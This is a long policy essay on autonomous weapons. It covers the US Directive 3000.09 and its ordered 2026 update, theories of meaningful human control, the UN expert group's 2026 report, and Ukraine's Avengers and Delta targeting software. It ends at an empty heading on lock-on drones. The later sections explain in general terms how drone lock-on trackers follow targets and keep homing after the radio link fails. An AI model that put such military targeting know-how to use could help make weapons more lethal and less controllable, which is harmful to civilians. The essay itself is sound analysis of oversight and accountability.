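The Pentagon can still build a weapon that the directive classes as autonomous. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He also said it does not cover early science and technology work.

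Three senior officials have to approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon goes through another review before troops get it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

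The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, provided they fire only at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against equipment;
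- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A supervised gun that shoots down drones approaching a barracks would be exempt. A drone that crosses the front line to search for tanks or soldiers fits none of the four exemptions, even if it is supervised.

Adding an autonomous mode to an existing weapon normally requires the same review. So does a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, intended targets or operating environment, if the change takes the weapon beyond what officials approved. A software update to a drone could be enough to require review. In cases of urgent military need, officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* is a legislative provision on notice of such waivers.

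It is hard to know how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the process.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, but like autonomous ones they must undergo a legal review and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The directive defines failures to include those caused by jamming, decoys, false signals and coding errors. The goal is to make unintended attacks acceptably rare, which does not mean reducing the risk to a minimum "by never engaging targets". A US version of a Ukrainian lock-on drone would therefore need to stay locked on the right truck during trials with jamming and decoys, even though nobody disputes that the pilot chose the truck.

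### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate".

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. The complaint about who decides is a little too strong. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that the design allows appropriate judgement, so in effect they decide. For semi-autonomous weapons, that duty falls on the military services and agencies that develop them, without the same outside check. Human Rights Watch also noticed that "shall" had become "will" in the new text. An unnamed Pentagon official told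 campaigners that the department had not meant this as a change.

The vagueness is deliberate. In 2016, according to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. A commander could exercise judgement while planning, by choosing an area with no civilians and a short time limit, and then launch a weapon that selects its own targets. The requirement does not mean that someone must control the weapon all the time or approve each target. If every target needed approval, the directive would not need a procedure for approving autonomous weapons.

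Other parts of the directive make the phrase more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions from the operator. This last rule would be hard to meet with a drone built to fly through jamming. If the drone loses its radio link, it cannot get instructions, so it needs a built-in way to break off the attack.

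### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The 2023 revision had been modest, and Garamone (2023) wrote for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the policy was unchanged. NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive, until then relatively obscure, had become central to a Washington argument about using AI in military operations.

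The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing and AI that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Read strictly, that standard would be difficult to meet for any weapon that operators cannot communicate with after launch, including some ordinary missiles. The memorandum does not call for changing the definition of an autonomous weapon or moving the line at target selection.

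Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week later. He feared that a rushed update would weaken testing and commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and that US troops and local civilians would be hurt as a result. He also warned that an allied country might close its bases or airspace to US forces after a serious accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by tampering with a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to limiting civilian harm. There was no draft for him to criticise, so he objected to what the update might do, and he was concerned more with safeguards than with definitions.

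A July article in Just Security argued for better definitions. Its main example is again a tank formation that breaks up, this time in the 20 minutes between a reconnaissance report and the arrival of a drone swarm. According to the article, it is unclear whether the swarm may then look for the individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike. The article called on the Pentagon to state how tightly bound a target group has to be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* called for a bigger change, extending the definition to the software that selects targets and commands the drones.

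The request for precision is a good one, because the existing terms are easy to misstate. The Just Security article paraphrases the semi-autonomous definition as covering a weapon that "can" engage only selected targets. This omits the word "intended", so the definition becomes a test of capability instead of purpose. The article also interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The directive only requires such weapons to have senior approval or a waiver, and outsiders don't know whether any has received either.

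The 90 days ran out on 3 September, a day before the UN group adopted its report. The US government had not published a new version of the directive by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays the *Washington Post*. None appears to have become public by early December either. The department could have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 directive is still the latest public version.

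The *Washington Post*'s reporting contains a hint about where US policy might be going. Tan relays that US and Russian diplomats pushed on the last day of the UN talks to delete several safeguards, including human review of targets identified by AI, and that the 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. This is only a hint, because a government can oppose making human judgement a legal standard, as the United States did in Geneva, and still require it in its own rules.

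The Pentagon wants more of these weapons quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for drone warfare is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. That deadline creates pressure to shorten the reviews, which officials could do without changing the definitions in the directive's glossary. A drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked would still be semi-autonomous. One that searches for trucks itself would still be autonomous, but it could reach US troops sooner.

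## Meaningful human control as a test

Under the US directive, a pilot who taps every box the software draws around a possible target has selected each of those targets, so the drone is still semi-autonomous. But the same pilot could fail a test of meaningful human control, which requires people to have enough understanding of an attack, and enough time and power over it, to be responsible for it.

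The UN characterization and the directive's definitions classify a weapon, or one use of it, by who or what selects the target. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted version of paragraph 25, which replaces the disputed phrase about lethal force with "in a way that results in loss of life". The test is still whether a human operator intervenes. Under both classifications, a human's hurried and badly informed choice of target counts as much as a careful one, although the directive separately requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement.

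A weapon can therefore fail this test even when a person fires it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The soldiers chose to fire with little information besides that classification, and a British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide.

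A weapon can also pass the test even if it selects its own target. Suppose a commander sends one to attack any tank it finds in a stretch of empty desert during the next ten minutes. The weapon selects the tank, but the commander may know enough about the place, the weapon and the likely result to take responsibility for the attack.

### Where the phrase came from

In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The proposed ban included robots under limited human supervision as well as those under none, according to Blanchard and Goussac's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The proposal left open how much supervision would be enough to exempt a weapon.

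In April 2013, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, published a paper on British policy that called on the government to commit to a standard of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Ministers had promised that humans would always control the country's weapons, but had not explained what control involved.

Tying control to the individual attack prevents one early approval from covering everything that follows. A general who approves a month-long campaign has some control over every strike in it, but has not judged any particular target. In a memorandum for diplomats later that year, Article 36 listed what such control would require. The people behind an attack need information about the area, the weapon's effects and why a machine has suggested a particular object. One of them must take a positive step to start the attack, and they must be accountable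 for its results.

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. They started from two situations that they expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer signals to, with no real awareness of what is going on.

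To avoid both, Roff and Moyes wanted technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and where they are using it. They must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Roff and Moyes apply these requirements across design and testing before a war, command decisions during it, and investigations afterwards. If recognition software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in fog and nobody has told the pilot, control failed months before the flight, even if the pilot watched the screen carefully.

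### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought the debate lacked a theory of what control is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapted one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons, which roughly means the process can produce a different action when there is a good reason for one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system of people and machines.

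The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a tank because its crew is firing on his troops, but the crew then climbs out and surrenders. A weapon that continues the attack because the tank still looks like a tank is no longer tracking the commander's reason. The system includes the pilot, so it can meet the condition even if the software can't recognize surrender, as long as the pilot sees the surrender and can still turn the drone away.

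The *tracing* condition concerns responsibility. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Knowledge scattered across the organisation doesn't meet the condition. If an engineer knows how often the software confuses vans with troop carriers but not where the drone will fly, and the pilot knows the village but not the error rate, neither can properly answer for the strike.

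Networked weapons make tracing harder. EJIL: Talk! describes a network of sensors, computers and weapons in which the units that identify, validate and attack a target may all change with the circumstances. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. For example, after a bad strike by such a network, investigators could find that every unit worked as its makers intended and that no commander knew which combination of units would act.

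Neither condition requires a button or a human in the loop. This is an advantage, because the theory can then explain why the Patriot crew was in a poor position and the desert commander in a better one. But the theory doesn't specify how responsive a system must be. An artillery shell can't respond to anything after it leaves the barrel, yet gunners still seem to control their fire, mainly because the shell lands near where they aimed it and their reasons for firing have had little time to change. How much tracking a weapon needs after launch depends on how long it flies and how widely it searches.

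### The ICRC's limits

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, meaning that they can anticipate, direct and limit them. It doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Controlling the effects is hardest when a match between sensor data and a target profile triggers the weapon, which is how the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon.

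Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed wording for a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ICRC is partly concerned about what happens outside war. Police might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups might modify the weapons.

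Article 36 also wants a ban on anti-personnel systems. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, it called such a ban critical for protecting civilians but did not expect governments to adopt one soon.

For autonomous weapons that neither ban covers, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, and would limit the area, duration and scale of use, including the number of engagements. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. The ICRC has not set maximum figures for area or duration, and it is hard to see how it could. One square kilometre for ten minutes may be a tight limit in a front-line forest that civilians left years ago, but the same limit could take in thousands of people in a town centre.

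The ICRC's limits on autonomous weapons don't apply to a drone that homes in on a truck the pilot has marked, because the ICRC doesn't count that drone as autonomous. The test of meaningful human control is wider and can still apply. For example, the pilot may not have had meaningful control if they marked a grey smudge after looking at it for two seconds.

### What the September 2026 UN report kept

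Governments had been moving away from a strict rule for some time. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited systems that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. Varella records that the chair later asked delegations whether people must always exercise direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or could sometimes exercise it beforehand. The expert group's December 2025 draft then described such judgement and control as something states need to comply with the law. UNODA's programme for the final session lists a side event by two civil-society groups with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

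In that session the delegates argued at length about word order. In den Bosch proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel's delegate preferred the new order because the old phrase could suggest that someone has to keep controlling the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its limits and the decision to activate it. Pakistan's delegate worried that, without "human" in front of it, readers might take "control" to include a machine controlling itself. In its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns.

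States also disagreed about how long a human judgement has to remain effective. Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate called this impossible, citing air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway answered that the wording didn't imply constant control, but that if the law requires a fresh judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway also objected to the idea that a determination made before activation is always sufficient, because the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. On Norway's reading, a drone flying without a radio link is a problem whenever relevant circumstances could change before it hits.

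The adopted report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and includes measures for exercising them, according to in den Bosch's statement to the United Nations preparatory meeting. Governments interpreted this quite differently. Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose what forms that control takes. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

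The adopted text omits much of the detail that would have given the requirement more substance. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and a comparison of the June draft with the adopted text by Oh Se-jin (2026), in the South Korean weekly *Hankyoreh 21*, identify most of the cuts in the table. The *Washington Post* reported the deletion of human review, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

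| Safeguard in earlier drafts | In the adopted report? |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control needed to comply with the law | Yes, as "control and human judgement" |
| No use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | No |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | No, but people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
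| Limit on the number of engagements | No |
| No material change to targets or mission limits unless a human makes or authorises it | No |
| Human review of military targets that AI identifies | No |
| Reference to ethical considerations | No |

The rule against unauthorised changes to targets seems to have been removed very late. Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a subparagraph on mission parameters a few hours before adoption. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) quotes one participant describing the closed final talks as "a death of a thousand cuts".

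Some of the cuts matter less than they appear to. The United States argued that the provision on anticipating and limiting effects repeated the general duty to use these weapons lawfully, and existing law already bans indiscriminate attacks. Oh also reports that Israel went further. Its delegate said the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of using it. Austria replied that the provision had long been in the text without complaint and fully reflected existing law. Deleting it avoided a new duty if Israel was right, but only left out a restatement of existing law if Austria was.

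The surviving language on understanding is weaker than it looks. Article 36 (2025) had listed as a main shortcoming of the draft that it did not clearly require users to adequately understand a system and its likely effects where they use it. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so his revised text would instead ensure that the system "can be understood". An army could meet that requirement by supplying a good manual, even if the pilot never read it.

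### Judgement, control and the charge of vagueness

The United States has long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if they approved its suggestions by reflex. It also argued that automation could help a weapon carry out a commander's intention more accurately than a person steering by hand.

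Both points are right, and the reflexive operator closely resembles the button-presser in Roff and Moyes's paper. But good judgment is of limited use to someone who cannot act on it. In September, Pakistan's delegate distinguished between acting with care and having the capacity to control the weapon. A diligent commander satisfies a requirement to act with care whatever the weapon can do next, while capacity depends on what the commander can make the weapon do. "Judgment" alone is adequate when little can change between the decision and the impact, but over a longer flight people also need some control.

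Critics also object that "meaningful" is too vague to apply because it sets no threshold, so any army can declare its own practice meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later explained the 2023 directive to reporters as a Pentagon official, argued that a demanding version of the standard might rule out weapons that armies have used for generations without anyone calling them autonomous. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often had only a rough idea of what their bombs would hit.

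Panama's delegate replied in Geneva that human control is neither new nor vague, because governments have discussed it in depth for more than ten years, but an idea can be discussed that long and still be vague. Norway's delegate gave a better reply, saying that "human judgment and control" gives a good deal of intuitive guidance and that governments could build a shared understanding of what it does and does not mean. The law of armed conflict already works this way. It forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions without putting a number on either, and military lawyers apply those words to particular attacks.

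More precise wording probably would not have satisfied every critic either. Russia, India and Israel complained on 2 September that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, explaining traceability, for example, as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. When Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, Pakistan answered that nobody was seeking it. Oh found none of the disputed terms in the adopted report.

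The lack of a threshold is still a weakness, because two honest lawyers could agree on every fact about a strike but disagree about whether the control was meaningful. They should at least be able to agree that one pilot had more control than another, and why.

### Four questions to ask about a strike

Most of what these authors and governments want from human control comes down to facts about a particular attack:

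1. **What did the person know?** This includes the target, the people near it and the weapon itself. A sharp live picture is better than a blurred or old one. A pilot who knows when the software tends to fail is better placed than one who knows only that it usually works.
2. **How specific was the choice?** The person may have chosen this truck, that column of trucks, or any truck in this wood. For a broader choice, the limits on area, duration and number of engagements matter more.
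3. **How long before impact did the person make it?** A drone that locks on from one kilometre away and flies at 80 kilometres an hour takes 45 seconds to arrive. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 60 metres in that time, enough to reach a truck from a nearby house.
4. **Could anyone reverse it?** That takes a working link, a command that makes the drone break off, and enough time to notice a problem and react. An abort button is useless if jamming has cut the connection.

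The answers have to be read together. A pilot who marks a clearly visible tank five seconds before impact can't realistically change course, but very little unforeseeable can go wrong in that time. If a drone spends an hour searching a wood for any tank and nobody can recall it, the person who launched it needs to know a great deal about who else might be in the wood. A late veto can make up for a broad order, provided the person using it sees the target well enough to recognise a mistake.

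The answers to these questions don't depend on whether a manufacturer calls its drone autonomous, and some are easier for outsiders to find than others. A brochure may give the lock-on range and the speed, which are enough to calculate the delay between lock-on and impact. It is much harder to establish what the pilot could see on the screen, unless someone kept the video.

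## Software that marks possible targets in drone video

Ukraine's forces keep a lot of drone video, some of which is used to train Avengers, the defence ministry's software for finding Russian equipment in live footage. Avengers works inside Delta, the military's shared digital map and messaging system. It draws a frame around something that looks like a vehicle, and people decide what to do next, so Avengers alone is easy to classify as not an autonomous weapon. Delta is harder to classify because it can show a marked vehicle to an armed drone crew within minutes.

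### From the video feed to the strike

Avengers began in 2022 as a volunteer project. According to CSIS, the team first collected footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, because Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine. After the Russians withdrew from the north, those cameras had little to film, so the team switched to drone video, in which the same tank can appear at any size and from any angle. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

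James Andreasen, a US Army chief warrant officer who spent six months with the command that coordinates aid to Ukraine, describes the current routine in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator watches thirty live feeds in Vezha, Delta's video module. Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one feed, which may come from another unit's drone. The operator looks at the vehicle and labels it as specifically as the picture allows, as "howitzer" if it is clear, or just as "car" or "unknown" if it isn't. The operator then publishes it to the Delta map with its coordinates, the time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it.

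The local commander, who often has authority to attack without asking a headquarters, decides whether to strike. A Delta module called Target Hub lists the units that could hit the target, and someone then sends a command to one of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026). The software narrows the choice of weapon, but people give the order and carry it out. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical FPV strike, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to engage.

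*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes one such attack, as seen from an underground command post in eastern Ukraine. The screens showed green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces and orange ones where the two were hard to tell apart. Then a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, a diamond appeared on the map, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

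The article doesn't explain how the system chose the colours. According to Andreasen, a person decides whether an object is friendly, enemy or unknown, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS has said that software can't yet tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. If software alone chose the red frame, it was very important that the duty officer looked at the screen.

The ministry's performance figures need some care because sources word them differently. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts the detection rate at 70 percent of "all enemy targets". Andreasen's 70 percent covers only the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video that Avengers processes, which excludes any the cameras missed. He also gives a detection time of about 2.2 seconds, but the ministry's text in Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem* has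 "as little as 2.2 seconds", which sounds like a best case.

Avengers may also cover less of the war than these figures suggest. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Avengers processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, a ministry announcement with figures up to June 2026, says Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day. The two announcements may not count streams in the same way, but if they do, Avengers examines fewer than one in twenty.

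### Avengers under the three tests

Avengers arguably identifies things, but it does not choose what to attack and has no weapon, so paragraph 25 of the UN report does not cover it.

Avengers is not an autonomous weapon under the US directive either. The United States told the UN expert group that its definitions focus on whether people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets", not on how sophisticated the software is. Nobody relies on Avengers for either task, so it would not be an autonomous weapon whether it found 70 percent of vehicles or 99 percent.

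Meaningful human control is a standard for attacks, so it can't be applied to Avengers alone. An attack that begins with an Avengers alert could meet it quite easily, because a person chooses the particular vehicle and, if an FPV drone makes the attack, its pilot sees the vehicle again on the drone's camera.

A target can move after it is marked and before anyone fires on it. An officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that it once took at least 20 minutes from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and now takes three to five. In five minutes, a truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres, and a person walking covers about 400 metres. Andreasen warns that an old coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone that works perfectly to the wrong place. A faster process makes that less likely, but also leaves people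 less time to study the picture. The gunners may never see the target, so they depend on the marker and on whoever is still watching the feed.

### Could detection, command software and drone form one weapon?

A weapon can consist of several machines in different places. Avengers, Delta and a drone may together be one weapon if Avengers finds a truck, Delta passes on its position and the drone destroys it.

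In the UN talks, this argument rested on the phrase "functionally integrated", which was probably dropped in the late switch to "operate together". The chair's final statement on paragraph 25, in the United Nations transcript, does not restore it. The change makes little difference to the argument, because under either wording the parts must also be able, in combination, to do the whole job without a person.

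| Link in the chain | How it works in Delta | What would make it automatic |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to map | A person reviews the object and publishes it | Software publishes it |
| From map to target | A commander decides to attack it | Software decides which objects to attack |
| From target to order | A person sends a command to a unit | Software sends an instruction straight to a drone |
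| From order to hit | A crew launches and flies the drone | The drone carries out the instruction with nobody confirming it |

Who chooses the targets matters most. Suppose a commander approves forty marked vehicles for attack, and software only assigns a drone to each one. Paragraph 25 does not cover this attack, even if nobody touches the controls afterwards, because people chose the targets. Now suppose people have only recorded the forty vehicles on a map, and software selects which to destroy. If drones then attack those vehicles without anyone stepping in, paragraph 25 covers the attack.

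When Ukraine's Ministry of Defence introduced Target Hub, it planned to connect the module to Vezha and to Mission Control, Delta's system for managing drone operations, according to its *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*. That would save people from copying information between programs. Each crew enters its own operational data in Mission Control, according to the ministry's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. The combination would count as an autonomous weapon only if the connection carried instructions that a drone could execute, and not only information for a person to read.

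Andreasen recommends that the US Army take a step in that direction by preferring drones that can "accept tasking" from a shared map. With such drones, a commander's click might be the only human step between an Avengers alert and an explosion. As long as the system can't proceed without the click, a person is still selecting the target. But if someone can turn off the requirement for a click, the combined system may already be "capable of" attacking without one, even if nobody ever turns it off.

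The US directive could also apply to a fully connected chain. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person. If command software picked the truck for a lock-on drone, no operator would have selected it, so the drone and the software together would seem to be an autonomous weapon, even though the drone had not changed.

In Delta today, people publish the objects, choose the targets, send the orders and fly the drones. CSIS writes that software of this kind will "eventually" make such decisions. Andreasen says systems that search for, select and engage targets by themselves are uncommon.

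### The CSIS proposal to count the software as a weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper published in July 2026, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be written to cover this kind of software before the software starts choosing targets. Bondar and her co-author, Matt Mande, would count "any agent" as an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent could be inside a munition or be the software that commands one.

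One argument is that the decision to strike is moving away from the aircraft. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and needs the Delta software to use them together. If a program in Delta starts choosing targets, officials who review drones one model at a time could approve every model without examining that program.

The existing directive arguably already covers this case, since its definition depends on who selects the target, not where the computer is. The proposal would still make a practical difference, because officials would have to review the command software itself, whichever drones it was connected to, and a substantial update to it would count as a change to a weapon. This seems sensible for a program that might direct hundreds of kinds of drone.

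Under the proposed definition, Avengers would still not be an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't select or engage targets. But CSIS says the directive would also cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much wider test. A frame around a truck can lead to a kill, and so can an answer from SPECTR, an AI assistant linked to Delta that commanders will soon test while planning attacks, according to Méheut and Konovalova. Andreasen reports that soldiers use general-purpose AI to translate and summarise documents, and a mistranslated radio intercept could also get someone killed.

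If the Pentagon applied the wide test literally, the senior officials who now review autonomous weapons might have to review translation software. Those reviews would leave them less time for armed drones and delay the programs from reaching troops, although CSIS wants the United States to field software like Delta quickly. It would also be hard to say where the weapon ended, because Delta takes in satellite images, data from acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Israel's worry in Geneva about including outside equipment seems justified here.

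The proposed definition is better than the explanation that follows it. The definition would cover a program that picks a truck and sends a drone after it, but not one that shows the truck to an officer. Even if the definition excludes Avengers, the software's users would still have a duty to verify a target before attacking it.

### Checking the label or deciding on the attack

Suppose Avengers puts a frame around a truck and an operator has to confirm it. If the operator checks only whether the object is a truck, the answer will nearly always be yes, but nobody will have considered whether to attack it. The ministry's list of targets in the Avengers training data includes tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft. A model trained on that list may mark the truck but not a family standing next to it, so the operator has to look outside the frame to notice them.

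The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction because tired analysts approve more suggestions than they can properly examine. The total number of detections doesn't show when that happens. The 12,000 a week reported in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* average about 70 an hour across all of Ukraine's forces, but one operator with thirty feeds during a Russian assault may have far too many to examine.

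The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning, and auditing how often people overrule the software. But approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. If 990 of 1,000 frames are correct, a careful operator will approve 99 percent of them, only one point less than a careless operator who approves everything. The ministry's 70 percent figure doesn't help, because it measures how many vehicles Avengers finds, not how many of its frames are mistaken. A more revealing test would be to insert known errors into the feeds, such as a tractor labelled as a howitzer, and count how many the operators reject.

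Later checks may depend on the first one. Andreasen praises Delta because each user inherits the work that others have already done on an object, but that includes any mistakes. A drone crew that sees a marker labelled "enemy howitzer" may assume that someone has verified it. Delta lets the crew open the original image or message the people who took it, so a second check can be independent if the crew has time and chooses to make one. Crews also have some incentive to strike a doubtful target, because Delta records confirmed hits for a programme that rewards the most successful drone units, and a crew that turns back has no hit to record.

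A person checking a target can change the outcome only if they can see something the label leaves out, have time to think, and can refuse. After the first drone missed the soldier near the tree line, two more teams had his position and a video of the failed attack. If he had then dropped his rifle and raised his hands, the diamond on the map would not have changed. Someone watching the live video would have had to notice his surrender and call off the attack.

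## Drones that home in on a target the pilot has chosen

A crew can call off an attack only while the drone still receives commands. A drone with lock-on doesn't need commands for the last part of its flight. Ukrainian crews want lock-on for this reason, but it also makes the drone harder to judge than software that only draws frames.

### From the mark on the screen to the impact

CSIS describes how a crew uses VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. The crew enters a PIN before the mission so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. The pilot flies the drone out by hand, with an enlarged view of the scene in a corner of the screen and a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the link. In heavy jamming, the pilot can switch on cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.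 When the pilot sees the target, they activate the lock.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes the TFL-1 guidance module, demonstrated to CSIS how a pilot hands control to the drone's onboard computer. The pilot flips one switch, a red square appears around a moving truck, and the computer takes over. One algorithm follows the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

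A basic tracker stores the appearance of the part of the picture that the pilot marked. In the next video frame, it searches the area around the target's last position and treats the best match as the target. It then corrects the drone's course and repeats the process, perhaps 30 times a second. If the target stays at the same point in the picture and grows larger, the drone is on a collision course. If the target moves left in the picture, the drone has to turn left.

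The tracker also has to keep revising its stored patch, because a truck looks 20 times wider from 20 metres away than from 400, and without revisions the tracker would soon stop recognising it. But each revision can take in a little of the background, and after several hundred revisions the tracker may be following a bush instead of the truck.

Shadows and tree lines cause similar trouble, because they break up the pixels that a simple tracker is following. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told the Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the target itself as it passes through them. That should make the lock harder to break, but it may also make a wrong match more convincing, since software that has learned what trucks look like can find another truck quite easily.

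Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, also takes over after an operator chooses a target. *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published in the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that the module can run on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2, a tiny computer popular with hobbyists.

If the link fails after the lock, the drone keeps homing in on the target, because all the computing happens on board. A VGI-9 pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone with the right-hand stick, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour. CSIS describes these as small adjustments to the point of impact and does not mention a command to break off the attack.

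### Lock distances, hit rates and numbers

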